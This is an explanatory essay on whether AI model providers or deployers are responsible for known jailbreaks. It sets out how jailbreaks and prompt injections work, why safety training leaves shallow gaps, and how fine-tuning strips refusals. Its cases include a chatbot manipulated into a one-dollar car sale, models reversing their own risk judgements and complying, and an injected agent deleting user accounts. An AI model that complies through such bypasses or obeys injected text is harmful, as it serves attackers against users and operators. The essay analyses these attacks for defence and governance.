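# Who Is Responsible for a Known Jailbreak: AI Model Providers and Deployers

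## Providers, deployers and known jailbreak failures

A jailbreak is a way of writing input that makes an AI model do something its safety training or safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for things like weapon designs and malicious software, but people keep finding wordings that get the answer anyway. Some of these techniques work repeatedly, on many different requests and on several companies' models, and are described in public reports.

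When a known jailbreak leads to harm, at least two organisations are usually involved. The provider trained the model and either released it or sells access to it. The deployer uses the model in a product, service or workplace, such as a bank's help desk or a tutoring app. European law has its own definitions of both terms, and its "provider" covers more companies. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but many deployers buy access to a model that they did not make and cannot inspect.

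Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Anyone who deploys a model should therefore expect some jailbreak to work on it, and the dispute is over who is responsible for known jailbreaks.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks an online pharmacy's chat assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. The pharmacy's software combines the question with a system prompt, which contains the pharmacy's standing instructions, and with any documents it has looked up, such as the leaflets for the two medicines. It then sends all of this to a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The host may be the model's provider or a cloud platform such as Amazon's AWS.

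A safeguard classifier on the host's side, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous material, may scan the bundle. If it finds nothing to block, the model generates a reply, which a classifier may also scan. If the pharmacy has connected tools, the model may output a request to look up the customer's order. The pharmacy's software then looks up the order, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back, repeating the process until there is an answer to show.

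Who controls each layer depends on how the pharmacy gets its model. It may buy access to a hosted model or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines.

| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Provider | Provider made it; deployer holds a copy and can train it further |
| Safeguard classifiers | Provider or host, plus any the deployer adds | Deployer, if it installs any |
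| Servers and access rules | Host | Deployer |
| System prompt, documents, tools | Deployer | Deployer |
| The message itself | User | User |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same line for hosted models. The provider controls training, the serving machinery and the access point, while the application's developer controls how the text that reaches the model is assembled. The paper also describes a messier arrangement, in which the deployer buys through a reseller and cannot verify which model it is getting. Responsibility is hardest to assign for retrieved documents. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the customer accountable for these documents when it runs everything itself. On a managed platform, the framework splits that accountability between customer and platform,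 and for a finished product it makes the application's developer accountable.

A model and its safeguards are separate, and a jailbreak may have to defeat both. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong classifiers, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In an older case, the two layers produced conflicting results. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a public notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a jailbreak that exploited the model's confusion about which historical period was under discussion. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the tester's message for violating its usage policies and then answered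 it.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and plain mistakes

Someone might jailbreak the pharmacy's assistant by wording a request for how to make a poison so that the model complies. In a prompt injection, a seller might hide an instruction in a product description so that the assistant recommends the seller's pills to every customer who asks about headaches, even though the customers have done nothing wrong.

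*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, defines jailbreaks by their goal and target, and prompt injection by its mechanism. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to extract content that the model learned to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or the user, because the model fails to separate instructions it should trust from other text. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is only prompt injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Tricking a bare model with no system prompt into producing content it learned to refuse is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override.

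Injection works because the system prompt, the customer's question and the leaflet all reach the model as one sequence of text, and, as Zhou and colleagues note, nothing in current models enforces the difference in rank between them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) identifies the user as the attacker in a typical jailbreak, whereas indirect injection arrives in web pages, emails or documents that the system fetches by itself. This matters for responsibility because the user is a wrongdoer in a typical jailbreak but often a victim in indirect injection.

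Some sources define these terms differently. Microsoft (2024) defines a jailbreak as any technique that can cause guardrails to fail, and counts indirect prompt injection as one of the two basic families of jailbreak. A single attack can also involve both injection and jailbreaking. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that an injection that hijacks an AI agent may then induce unsafe use of its tools.

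CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot contradicted the company's policy on bereavement fares, an ordinary error that involved no attacker. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and made it pay the customer $812.02. CoSAI also cites a car dealership whose chatbot a customer manipulated into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Under the definitions in *SoK*, this attack looks like injection rather than a jailbreak, since the customer overrode the dealer's instructions and got nothing that safety training forbids.

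A model may also answer a harmful request that uses no attack technique, which is a failure but not a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the two by testing a system on the plain harmful request first, then on the same request transformed by an attack technique, and measuring how much the system's behaviour worsens.

### A class of inputs and a rate of failure

Microsoft calls jailbreaks a group of methodologies, which is more accurate than the common idea of a jailbreak as a single string that works until someone blocks it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack more precisely as a transformation that turns a harmful request into a new prompt, and a jailbreaking method as a process for producing such transformations. One method can generate any number of prompts. A failure pattern is the whole class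 of inputs on which a model's safeguards fail repeatedly and at a measurable rate, and blocking one input in the class does not block the others.

Jailbreaks differ in breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few. Anthropic further divides the narrow ones by whether they reach anything harmful. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, so some jailbreaks unlock only material inside that margin. The same jailbreak can also work on several companies' services. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reported two techniques that worked with almost identical wording on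 services from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others.

The usual measure of a pattern is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that the judge counts as successes ÷ all attempts

The judge may be a person, another AI model or a crude keyword search. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that success rates often cannot be meaningfully compared. One team may choose easier requests than another, use a more generous judge, or run the model under a different system prompt. Teams also count attempts differently. If a technique works on 1 per cent of single tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Two teams could therefore accurately report 1 per cent and 63 per cent for the same weakness.

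A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each successful jailbreak does. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* distinguishes the hazard (the kind of harm), the attack (the means of causing it) and the risk (the likelihood and severity of the harm combined). Microsoft likewise argues that a jailbreak should have no severity of its own, because a technique that causes a contained incident when it shows forbidden text to one user causes a worse one in a system that acts automatically. The pharmacy's choice of tools therefore changes the risk even if the model's failure rate stays the same.

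### Known to whom, and since when

A failure is known to a party if someone told the party about it, or if the party found it or could have learned of it from public sources. The same failure can therefore be known to one company but not to another.

According to SC Media, David Kuszmar discovered the historical-period jailbreak in November 2024 and tried without success to reach OpenAI directly before turning to CERT/CC. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its notice on 30 January 2025, writing that OpenAI had by then mitigated the flaw. Going by that notice, a company that had built a product on the same model had no way to know about the flaw before the end of January, about six weeks after CERT/CC notified OpenAI.

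When a jailbreak works on many companies' models, the companies may learn of it on different dates. CERT/CC told OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek about the two cross-company techniques on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and told the public on 25 April. On 1 April, Meta knew of the failure, but CERT/CC had not yet told X.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence that it drew out guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Under the definition above, xAI knew about the jailbreak from the day Barton-Cooper sent the report, whether or not any employee read it.

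Parties can also know different amounts about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release on 9 June 2026, and a report of it reached the US government. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. That day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence, though Anthropic had reviewed a report that it took to be the basis of the order. Two weeks later CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

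The fix was partial, as such fixes tend to be. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests, and the model became available again on 1 July. An attacker can still get through by repeating the attempt if the remaining failures are random, or by finding one wording that works if they depend on wording. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

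Public knowledge changes how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives a higher score to a technique that anyone can find online. Public knowledge can also lower the score. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been very serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same behavior scores zero now that every scanner detects it.

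### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about jailbreaks quickly become confused because "responsible" has several meanings. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, separates them using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification.

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it. The user, the provider and the pharmacy all caused the poison recipe to appear in that chat window, because it would not have appeared if any one of them had been absent. Responsibility can also mean having a duty, which comes with a role, to prevent the harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on human-AI military teams, quotes a declaration that phrases this sense as the question "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" Responsibility can also mean having to answer for the harm, which is being open to blame, or having to pay for it, as the airline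 did.

Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that it is doubtful they deserve blame. A provider or deployer may have the same excuse if no one had warned it about a jailbreak and it could not have found out. The date of the warning matters because the excuse weakens from then on.

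A party can be legally required to pay for harm it did not cause. An employer, for example, may have to compensate the victim of an employee's negligence without having been negligent itself. *What's my role?* allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without contributing causally to the harm, so it fits ordinary law better than *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which treats having caused the harm as a necessary condition of both blame and legal liability.

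Industry frameworks focus almost entirely on dividing up tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles, from cloud company to customer. CoSAI requires exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another, the application's developer for guardrails and access controls, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could access.

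CoSAI says accountability here "traces cleanly", which is true of the repair work. But in its own example, several parties' controls may have failed at once, and assigning repairs does not settle how to divide the blame or the costs. CoSAI acknowledges this and leaves liability to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

The usual division carries over from such lists into arguments about blame and money, often without anyone noting that its meaning has changed. It holds the provider responsible for the defect in the model and the deployer responsible for choosing to use that model in a given setting.

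## What makes a failure a training-level defect

The usual division of responsibility between providers and deployers works only if someone can tell a defect in the model from a fault in the product around it. A training-level defect is a weakness in the trained model, so it appears in any product that uses that model. Researchers understand fairly well why safety training leaves such weaknesses.

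### Why safety training leaves gaps

Providers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text, and by the end it can produce almost any kind of writing in that text, including dangerous instructions. The provider then trains it on a much smaller set of examples and ratings to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. In 2023, Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two features of this later training, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by their account.

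Wei and colleagues pointed first to a conflict of aims, since providers train the model both to help and to refuse. As *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises the idea, an attacker supplies a context that favours helping so strongly that it overrides the safety training. The conflict is sometimes visible in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that such models often identified a request as risky early in their reasoning, then reversed that assessment and answered.

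They also pointed to uneven coverage. Pretraining exposes the model to nearly every style and format, while safety training uses limited data and fits the patterns in it too closely. The model can therefore understand a request in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, gave an example in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). His team needed about five hours to break one model's protections on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. He attributed the difference to companies' targeted investment. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, describes the general problem well. The model learned something that produces refusals on familiar inputs, but it was not the intended rule.

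In 2024 Qi and colleagues added a finding about where in an answer the safety training acts. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. Once an answer has opened with an apology and a refusal, even a model without safety training would keep refusing, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this to explain the pattern mathematically. At later positions, the model already predicts the desired refusal, so training has almost no error left to correct. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a training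 signal that weakens as the answer gets longer. On either explanation, if something keeps the answer from opening with a refusal, the rest comes from probabilities that safety training barely changed.

More recent work shows that in reasoning models, the opening word is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that agreeable openings such as "Okay" rise towards the top of these models' predictions, and refusals sink, even when the model goes on to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that first word, in four open-weight reasoning models. The classifier predicted whether the model would finally refuse, with scores between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the word itself did little better than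 chance.

The signal was weak through most of the request and jumped near its end, before any visible reasoning. When Ri and colleagues kept the first fifth of the reasoning and regenerated the rest, the outcome seldom changed. About three quarters of the apparent reversals came when the outcome was already nearly certain, so some of those that *When Models Outthink Their Safety* describes may have had little effect on the answer. Qi and colleagues were right that the outcome is settled early, but in these models it is settled as the model finishes reading the request, and further reasoning mostly doesn't change it.

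Different training can change this. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write a short assessment and then an explicit decision before answering, and the effect of the training was spread across the assessment instead of concentrated in the first few words.

Even well-designed training draws only an approximate line between what to answer and what to refuse. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, treat safety training as reweighting. In simplified form:

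P_after(answer | request) = P_before(answer | request) × w ÷ Z

Here w is a weight that is small for harmful answers, and Z rescales the total to 1. If w is never zero, every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. They also put filters around a range of models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero in every case. This is weak evidence because harmful output was identified by a keyword search, which could have flagged harmless text. The mathematics also doesn't determine the remaining rate of harmful answers, which could be one in ten or one in a billion.

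*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) presents a related result, showing that small changes to a harmful request can make a model answer instead of refuse, even while it still internally represents the request as harmful. Removing every such weakness would put demands on the same parts of the model that produce ordinary helpful answers, so safety would trade off against usefulness. The result depends on several assumptions about how models represent harm, and it doesn't show how severe the trade-off is.

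### Separating the model from the deployment

Training leaves gaps, but a particular failure may have another cause. The pharmacy's assistant might have produced a poison recipe because of a gap in its training, or because someone at the pharmacy instructed it to answer every question about substances in full.

A tester can check whether a failure is a training-level defect by keeping the model fixed and varying everything the deployer controls: the system prompt, the documents, the tools and the kind of user. The tester runs the same failure pattern many times in each configuration and records the attack success rate. If a technique works 40 per cent of the time with no system prompt, 35 per cent with the pharmacy's and 38 per cent with a tutoring app's, the failure persists across configurations, so it lies in the model. If the rates are 0, 38 and 0 per cent, the pharmacy should check its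 own instructions.

Real results will often fall between these. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety reminders in the system prompt made a model more resistant to jailbreaks. A deployer could, for example, cut a jailbreak's success rate from 40 per cent to 15 by adding a paragraph to the prompt. The weakness would still not be the deployer's, because it is present in every deployment and the paragraph only compensates for it. Leaving out the reminder would matter, though, if the provider had told customers that its safety claims assumed one.

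When a tester outside the provider applies this test to a hosted model, they see the trained model and its safeguard classifiers as a single system and cannot tell which of them failed. This hardly affects who should act when the provider runs both. It matters when another company hosts the model, because the host may have compressed it or changed how it picks each token, and either change can alter how often the model refuses.

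The evidence so far approximates this test. In notice VU#667211, CERT/CC reported two jailbreaks, one that worked on eight companies' services and another that worked on seven. The services ran different models, so a careless instruction in one product cannot explain the result. CERT/CC concluded that there was "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". However, it reported no success rates and rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own.

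DeepSeek's reply is the only company statement the notice includes. The company said that the model had made up the internal settings it seemed to reveal and that no information had leaked. It therefore regarded the problem as "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC accordingly lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the notice's body names DeepSeek among the affected services.

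DeepSeek's reply addresses a narrower question than who is responsible. A weakness can come from training without being a flaw in the architecture, the network's underlying design. DeepSeek conceded that its safeguards could be bypassed and treated fixing them as its own job, which is roughly what one would expect from a provider whose model has a training-level defect.

A later study made a more controlled comparison. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests each, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. Here are some of the results, with size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

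| Model | Size | Success, plain request | Success, inside a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% |

The failure rate depends heavily on the model. Within the Qwen and Llama families it falls steeply with size, but the small Phi-3.5-mini did better than the much larger Mixtral, so size alone is a poor guide. The templates multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 18, depending on the model. Pal acknowledges that the design mixes size with other differences, since the small models ran in compressed form on a rented machine, the large ones ran on hosted services, and the Llama models span two generations. An earlier benchmark, HarmBench,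 found no effect of size within families.

Pal also sent identical prompts through connections in five cities on three continents and found no detectable effect of location. This was the study's only test of a deployment variable, and it was weak. It could have missed a five-point difference for a single city, and most of the models sat behind a gateway that may have hidden the city from the model's host. The result is consistent with these failures recurring wherever the model is deployed, but a study that varied system prompts and tools would test this much better.

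### The case for holding the provider responsible

When a failure lies in the model, the argument that the provider should correct it has four premises: the provider's training produced the weakness, the weakness is present in every deployment, the provider can change it, and whoever creates a hazard and can change it should correct it.

The premise about origin usually holds. An attacker exploits the gap but did not create it, and neither did the pharmacy. The premise is harder to apply when several companies have shaped one model, as when a startup builds its product on another firm's open-weight model or a host compresses the model to save money. "The provider" then means whoever did the training that opened the gap, and identifying them may require comparing each version with the one before it.

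A model's tendency to fail carries over from one deployment to another, but the harm does so much less, because it depends on what the deployer has connected the model to. The provider's training explains why a pharmacy and a bank have the same weakness, but not why the bank let the model move money. The failure rate also changes with instructions and added filters, as the work on safety reminders shows.

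Evidence that providers can alter the weakness has become much stronger. Davies described two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public technique it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for the second. Across models, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so he credited companies' investment in additional training and classifiers. Some of that investment went into safeguards around the model, which make the trained weakness harder to reach but don't remove it. The discussion of repair considers whether a provider can fix the model itself and what it can do about copies that people have already downloaded.

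A company doesn't have a duty to change its product just because others can misuse it. For example, nobody expects a knife maker to sell blunt knives. Refusal is different because the provider offers it as a feature. Zhou and colleagues describe a jailbreak as an attempt to break the provider's promise that the model will refuse certain requests. A company that makes this promise, uses it to help sell the model and could keep it better has a clear reason to act when the model fails to refuse.

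The premise also combines two grounds for responsibility, having made the hazard and being able to alter it, but a party can meet one without the other. A cloud host can often add a classifier to a model it did not train, and a provider that has gone out of business can no longer alter the model it trained. The argument does not settle these cases or who pays for harm. The deployer still has duties of its own, because two parties can both be obliged to act on the same danger.

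### The objection that safety is not a property of models

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that providers usually cannot ensure safety at the level of the model, because safety depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email with a dangerous link or attachment. A model that writes the email does not see what the link leads to, so the only way to stop it writing phishing emails is to stop it writing emails. They conclude that defences belong mostly outside the model.

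Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action may be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and leave out who is using the system and for what.

But the phishing example involves no jailbreak. AI Snake Oil limits its claim to misuse that breaks none of the model's safety training, and calls jailbreaks "potentially fixable". A model that writes a persuasive email has done what its provider intended, whereas one that gives instructions for a nerve agent after a jailbreak has done what its provider trained it not to do. A tester can establish the latter without knowing anything about the person who asked. The essay also allows exceptions to its claim, such as sexual images of children,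 which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to the original essay, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. One reader of the original essay wrote that it confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough for safety with the claim that they cannot be a problem. Another, who teaches law, pointed out that planes and medicines can also be misused, and that societies still regulate how safe they are in ordinary use.

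Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, draw what seems the best distinction, between harmful text and harmful actions. A provider can in principle train a model not to produce harmful text, such as weapon instructions. Whether an action such as deleting a customer's account is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, which cannot be determined from the model's output. They conclude that action safety requires limits outside the model on what each action may do. This goes a bit too far for jailbreaks, since a provider can still be at fault if a known technique reliably makes the model ignore restrictions stated in the model's context. But because authorisation matters, the provider cannot guarantee the safety of an action whose limits only the deployer knows.

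### The objection that every model has the weakness

If every model fails, the failure may be a limit of the technology rather than a defect in anyone's product. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, supports the premise, since its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI security policy, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Theoretical work by Dutt and Chen and their colleagues also supports this view.

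The objection leaves out how much models differ. AISI also reports that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak is rising for some models and some kinds of request. Davies found that recent models from different providers took from about thirty minutes to about five hours to jailbreak, and that open-weight models were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the same variation in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models with an automated toolkit that recombined known techniques. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal attack that worked across every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The testers found no universal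 attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,000.

These figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with one toolkit, and FAR.AI says a skilled attacker would do better. They cover each company's classifiers as well as its trained model. Still, a limit of the technology should affect every company that uses it, so it cannot explain a difference of more than two hundredfold between companies. It probably does explain why some jailbreaks remain, at least for now. Failing against a technique that competitors already block is a defect in the ordinary sense of the word, though European and common law each have their own tests for the legal term.

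FAR.AI bases its proposed minimum standard on this idea, including only defences that some developer already runs. If every developer invested too little, however, a comparison with competitors would reveal no defects. The comparison also needs an agreed measure, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

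### When the deployer has retrained the model

Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records and unintentionally weakens the model's refusals, which happens easily. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compared models before and after further training in mathematics, science or programming, with nothing harmful in the training data. The original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests, and the retrained versions with between 60 and 95 per cent. As few as a thousand training examples could be enough, and nobody could have predicted the effect from the examples.

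*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) connects this to the finding about opening words. Much of a model's refusal behaviour depends on a fairly small set of tokens, and further training can lower the model's confidence in them. The paper's method keeps that confidence steady during fine-tuning, which suggests that whoever fine-tunes a model can do something to protect its refusals.

Training meant to improve safety can make a model less safe. Li and Zhao describe an open-weight model fine-tuned to reject prompt injections. In a set of disguised attacks, it deleted a user's account 78 per cent of the time, but the original model refused these attacks.

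The test for a training-level defect still works when a deployer has fine-tuned the model, but the fixed model has to be the original. The test runs the same failure pattern on the original and the fine-tuned version under the same instructions. If the original refuses and the new version answers, the deployer's training produced the weakness, the weakness appears only where the deployer's version is used, and the deployer can undo it. The deployer is then responsible for the change for the same reason the provider is responsible for the original, and for this purpose it has become a provider. If the original already failed 30 per cent of the time and the new version fails 70 per cent, the original provider still has a defect to correct and the deployer has made it worse.

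The original provider is still partly responsible, however. If light, harmless retraining reliably removes refusals, the model was already fragile when sold, and a provider that encourages customers to fine-tune it should at least say so. The provider bears more responsibility when the customer uses the provider's own fine-tuning service, because the provider can check the retrained model before handing it over. Zhou and colleagues place those services in the layer the provider controls, alongside the original training, and note that attackers have used them to deliberately remove safety training. A pharmacy that downloads a model and retrains it on its own machines has to check the result itself.

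### When the provider's policy allows the answer

A model may also give a dangerous-looking answer because its provider never meant it to refuse. Like a defect, the answer will persist when the system prompt, tools and user change. But it is not a jailbreak, because there is no safeguard to defeat. The test identifies only the cause of a behaviour. Calling the behaviour a failure also requires knowing what the provider intended.

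Outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure is a training-level defect. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a model from xAI did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. The post treats this as a reason to doubt the company's safety claims, but allows that the behaviour might be intentional and the safeguards narrow but effective. Such doubts are hard to settle because, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results.

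Permissive policies can be reasonable because toxicologists need to discuss poisons and security researchers need to discuss attacks. A provider that refuses everything alarming would fail many legitimate users. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest treating alignment, which follows preferences and context, as a separate goal from hard limits, which should hold whoever is asking and however hard they try. A provider has wide latitude over alignment, but a policy of answering requests for sarin synthesis would be hard to defend.

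So the provider is responsible here for a decision, and the remedy is to change the policy rather than patch the model. If the pharmacy's assistant explains how to make a poison because a jailbreak bypassed the safety training, the pharmacy can report a defect and expect a fix. If the provider's published policy permits the answer, the model works as described, and the pharmacy must add its own restrictions or choose another model. If the provider has published no policy, neither the pharmacy nor anyone investigating afterwards can tell which case applies.

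## Why the choice of setting is the deployer's

The argument for deployer responsibility starts from the fact that the deployer chooses the setting. If a pharmacy puts a model with a gap in its refusals in charge of orders, the pharmacy made that decision, not the provider that trained the model. How much harm a known failure does depends on who can reach the model, what the model can do and what is at stake. The deployer chooses these things, and the provider often cannot see them. A deployer that places a model with a known failure in a particular setting should therefore answer for that choice.

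### The same failure in two settings

Suppose, using invented figures, that a known jailbreak succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts against a model that two companies use. Staff at an engineering firm use it to summarise documents. They hold 1,000 conversations a day with it, and 1 in 10,000 is hostile, meaning that somebody tries the jailbreak once. An online pharmacy uses it for a public assistant that can place orders. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, and 1 in 500 is hostile.

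successes per year = conversations per day × 365 × hostile share × success rate

Engineering firm: 1,000 × 365 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 ≈ 0.7

Pharmacy: 50,000 × 365 × 1/500 × 0.02 = 730

The two companies use the same model with the same weakness, but the pharmacy suffers a thousand times as many successful attacks. Its heavier traffic accounts for a factor of fifty. The remaining factor of twenty comes from opening the assistant to strangers, who risk less than employees using a work account.

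Suppose the provider ships a fix that stops 99 per cent of successful attacks. The pharmacy's total falls to about 7 a year, and the engineering firm can expect one in about 137 years. If the pharmacy removes the ordering tool instead, it still has 730 a year, but a successful attacker gets text instead of medicine. To compare the two measures, suppose a successful attack causes $500 of harm on average with the tool and $5 without it.

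| | Successes a year | Average harm | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 730 | $500 | $365,000 |
| Provider's fix | 7.3 | $500 | $3,650 |
| No ordering tool | 730 | $5 | $3,650 |
| Both | 7.3 | $5 | $36.50 |

The fix changes how often the jailbreak works and the pharmacy's decision changes how much each success matters, so their effects multiply.

The count of 730 assumes one attempt per hostile conversation, but some attackers try many times. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. After the provider's fix, that probability falls to about 2 per cent, but an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts still has about an 86 per cent chance of success. The pharmacy can limit attempts by requiring customers to log in and suspending an account after five suspicious requests, which reduces the chance of success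 against the unfixed model to about 10 per cent per account. Real attempts are rarely fully independent, so these figures are only a guide.

The setting matters much less when the forbidden text is itself dangerous. An attacker who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a nerve agent can use them elsewhere, whether or not the assistant can place orders. If the pharmacy closed its assistant to strangers, the attacker would try another public product built on the same model. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, say that harms of this kind are rare because most abilities have both good and bad uses. But these harms can be among the gravest that a jailbreak causes, and the argument for deployer responsibility is weakest for them.

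### What the deployer chooses and what the provider can see

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out that deployers control who uses an AI system, for what tasks and with what human checks. The pharmacy chose to open its assistant to the public, connect it to the order system and dispatch orders without a pharmacist's approval. The provider can forbid certain uses in its terms or refuse a customer, but it sets those limits for customers in general, and the pharmacy makes its own choices within them.

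How much of this the provider can see depends on how the pharmacy gets its model. If the pharmacy runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the provider sees nothing. If the provider hosts the model, requests pass through its servers, so it could learn that the assistant places orders. It still could not tell whether a pharmacist checks each order, whether the order system caps quantities, or how many of the pharmacy's customers are children. The provider would also have to examine thousands of deployers' products to learn even what the prompts reveal.

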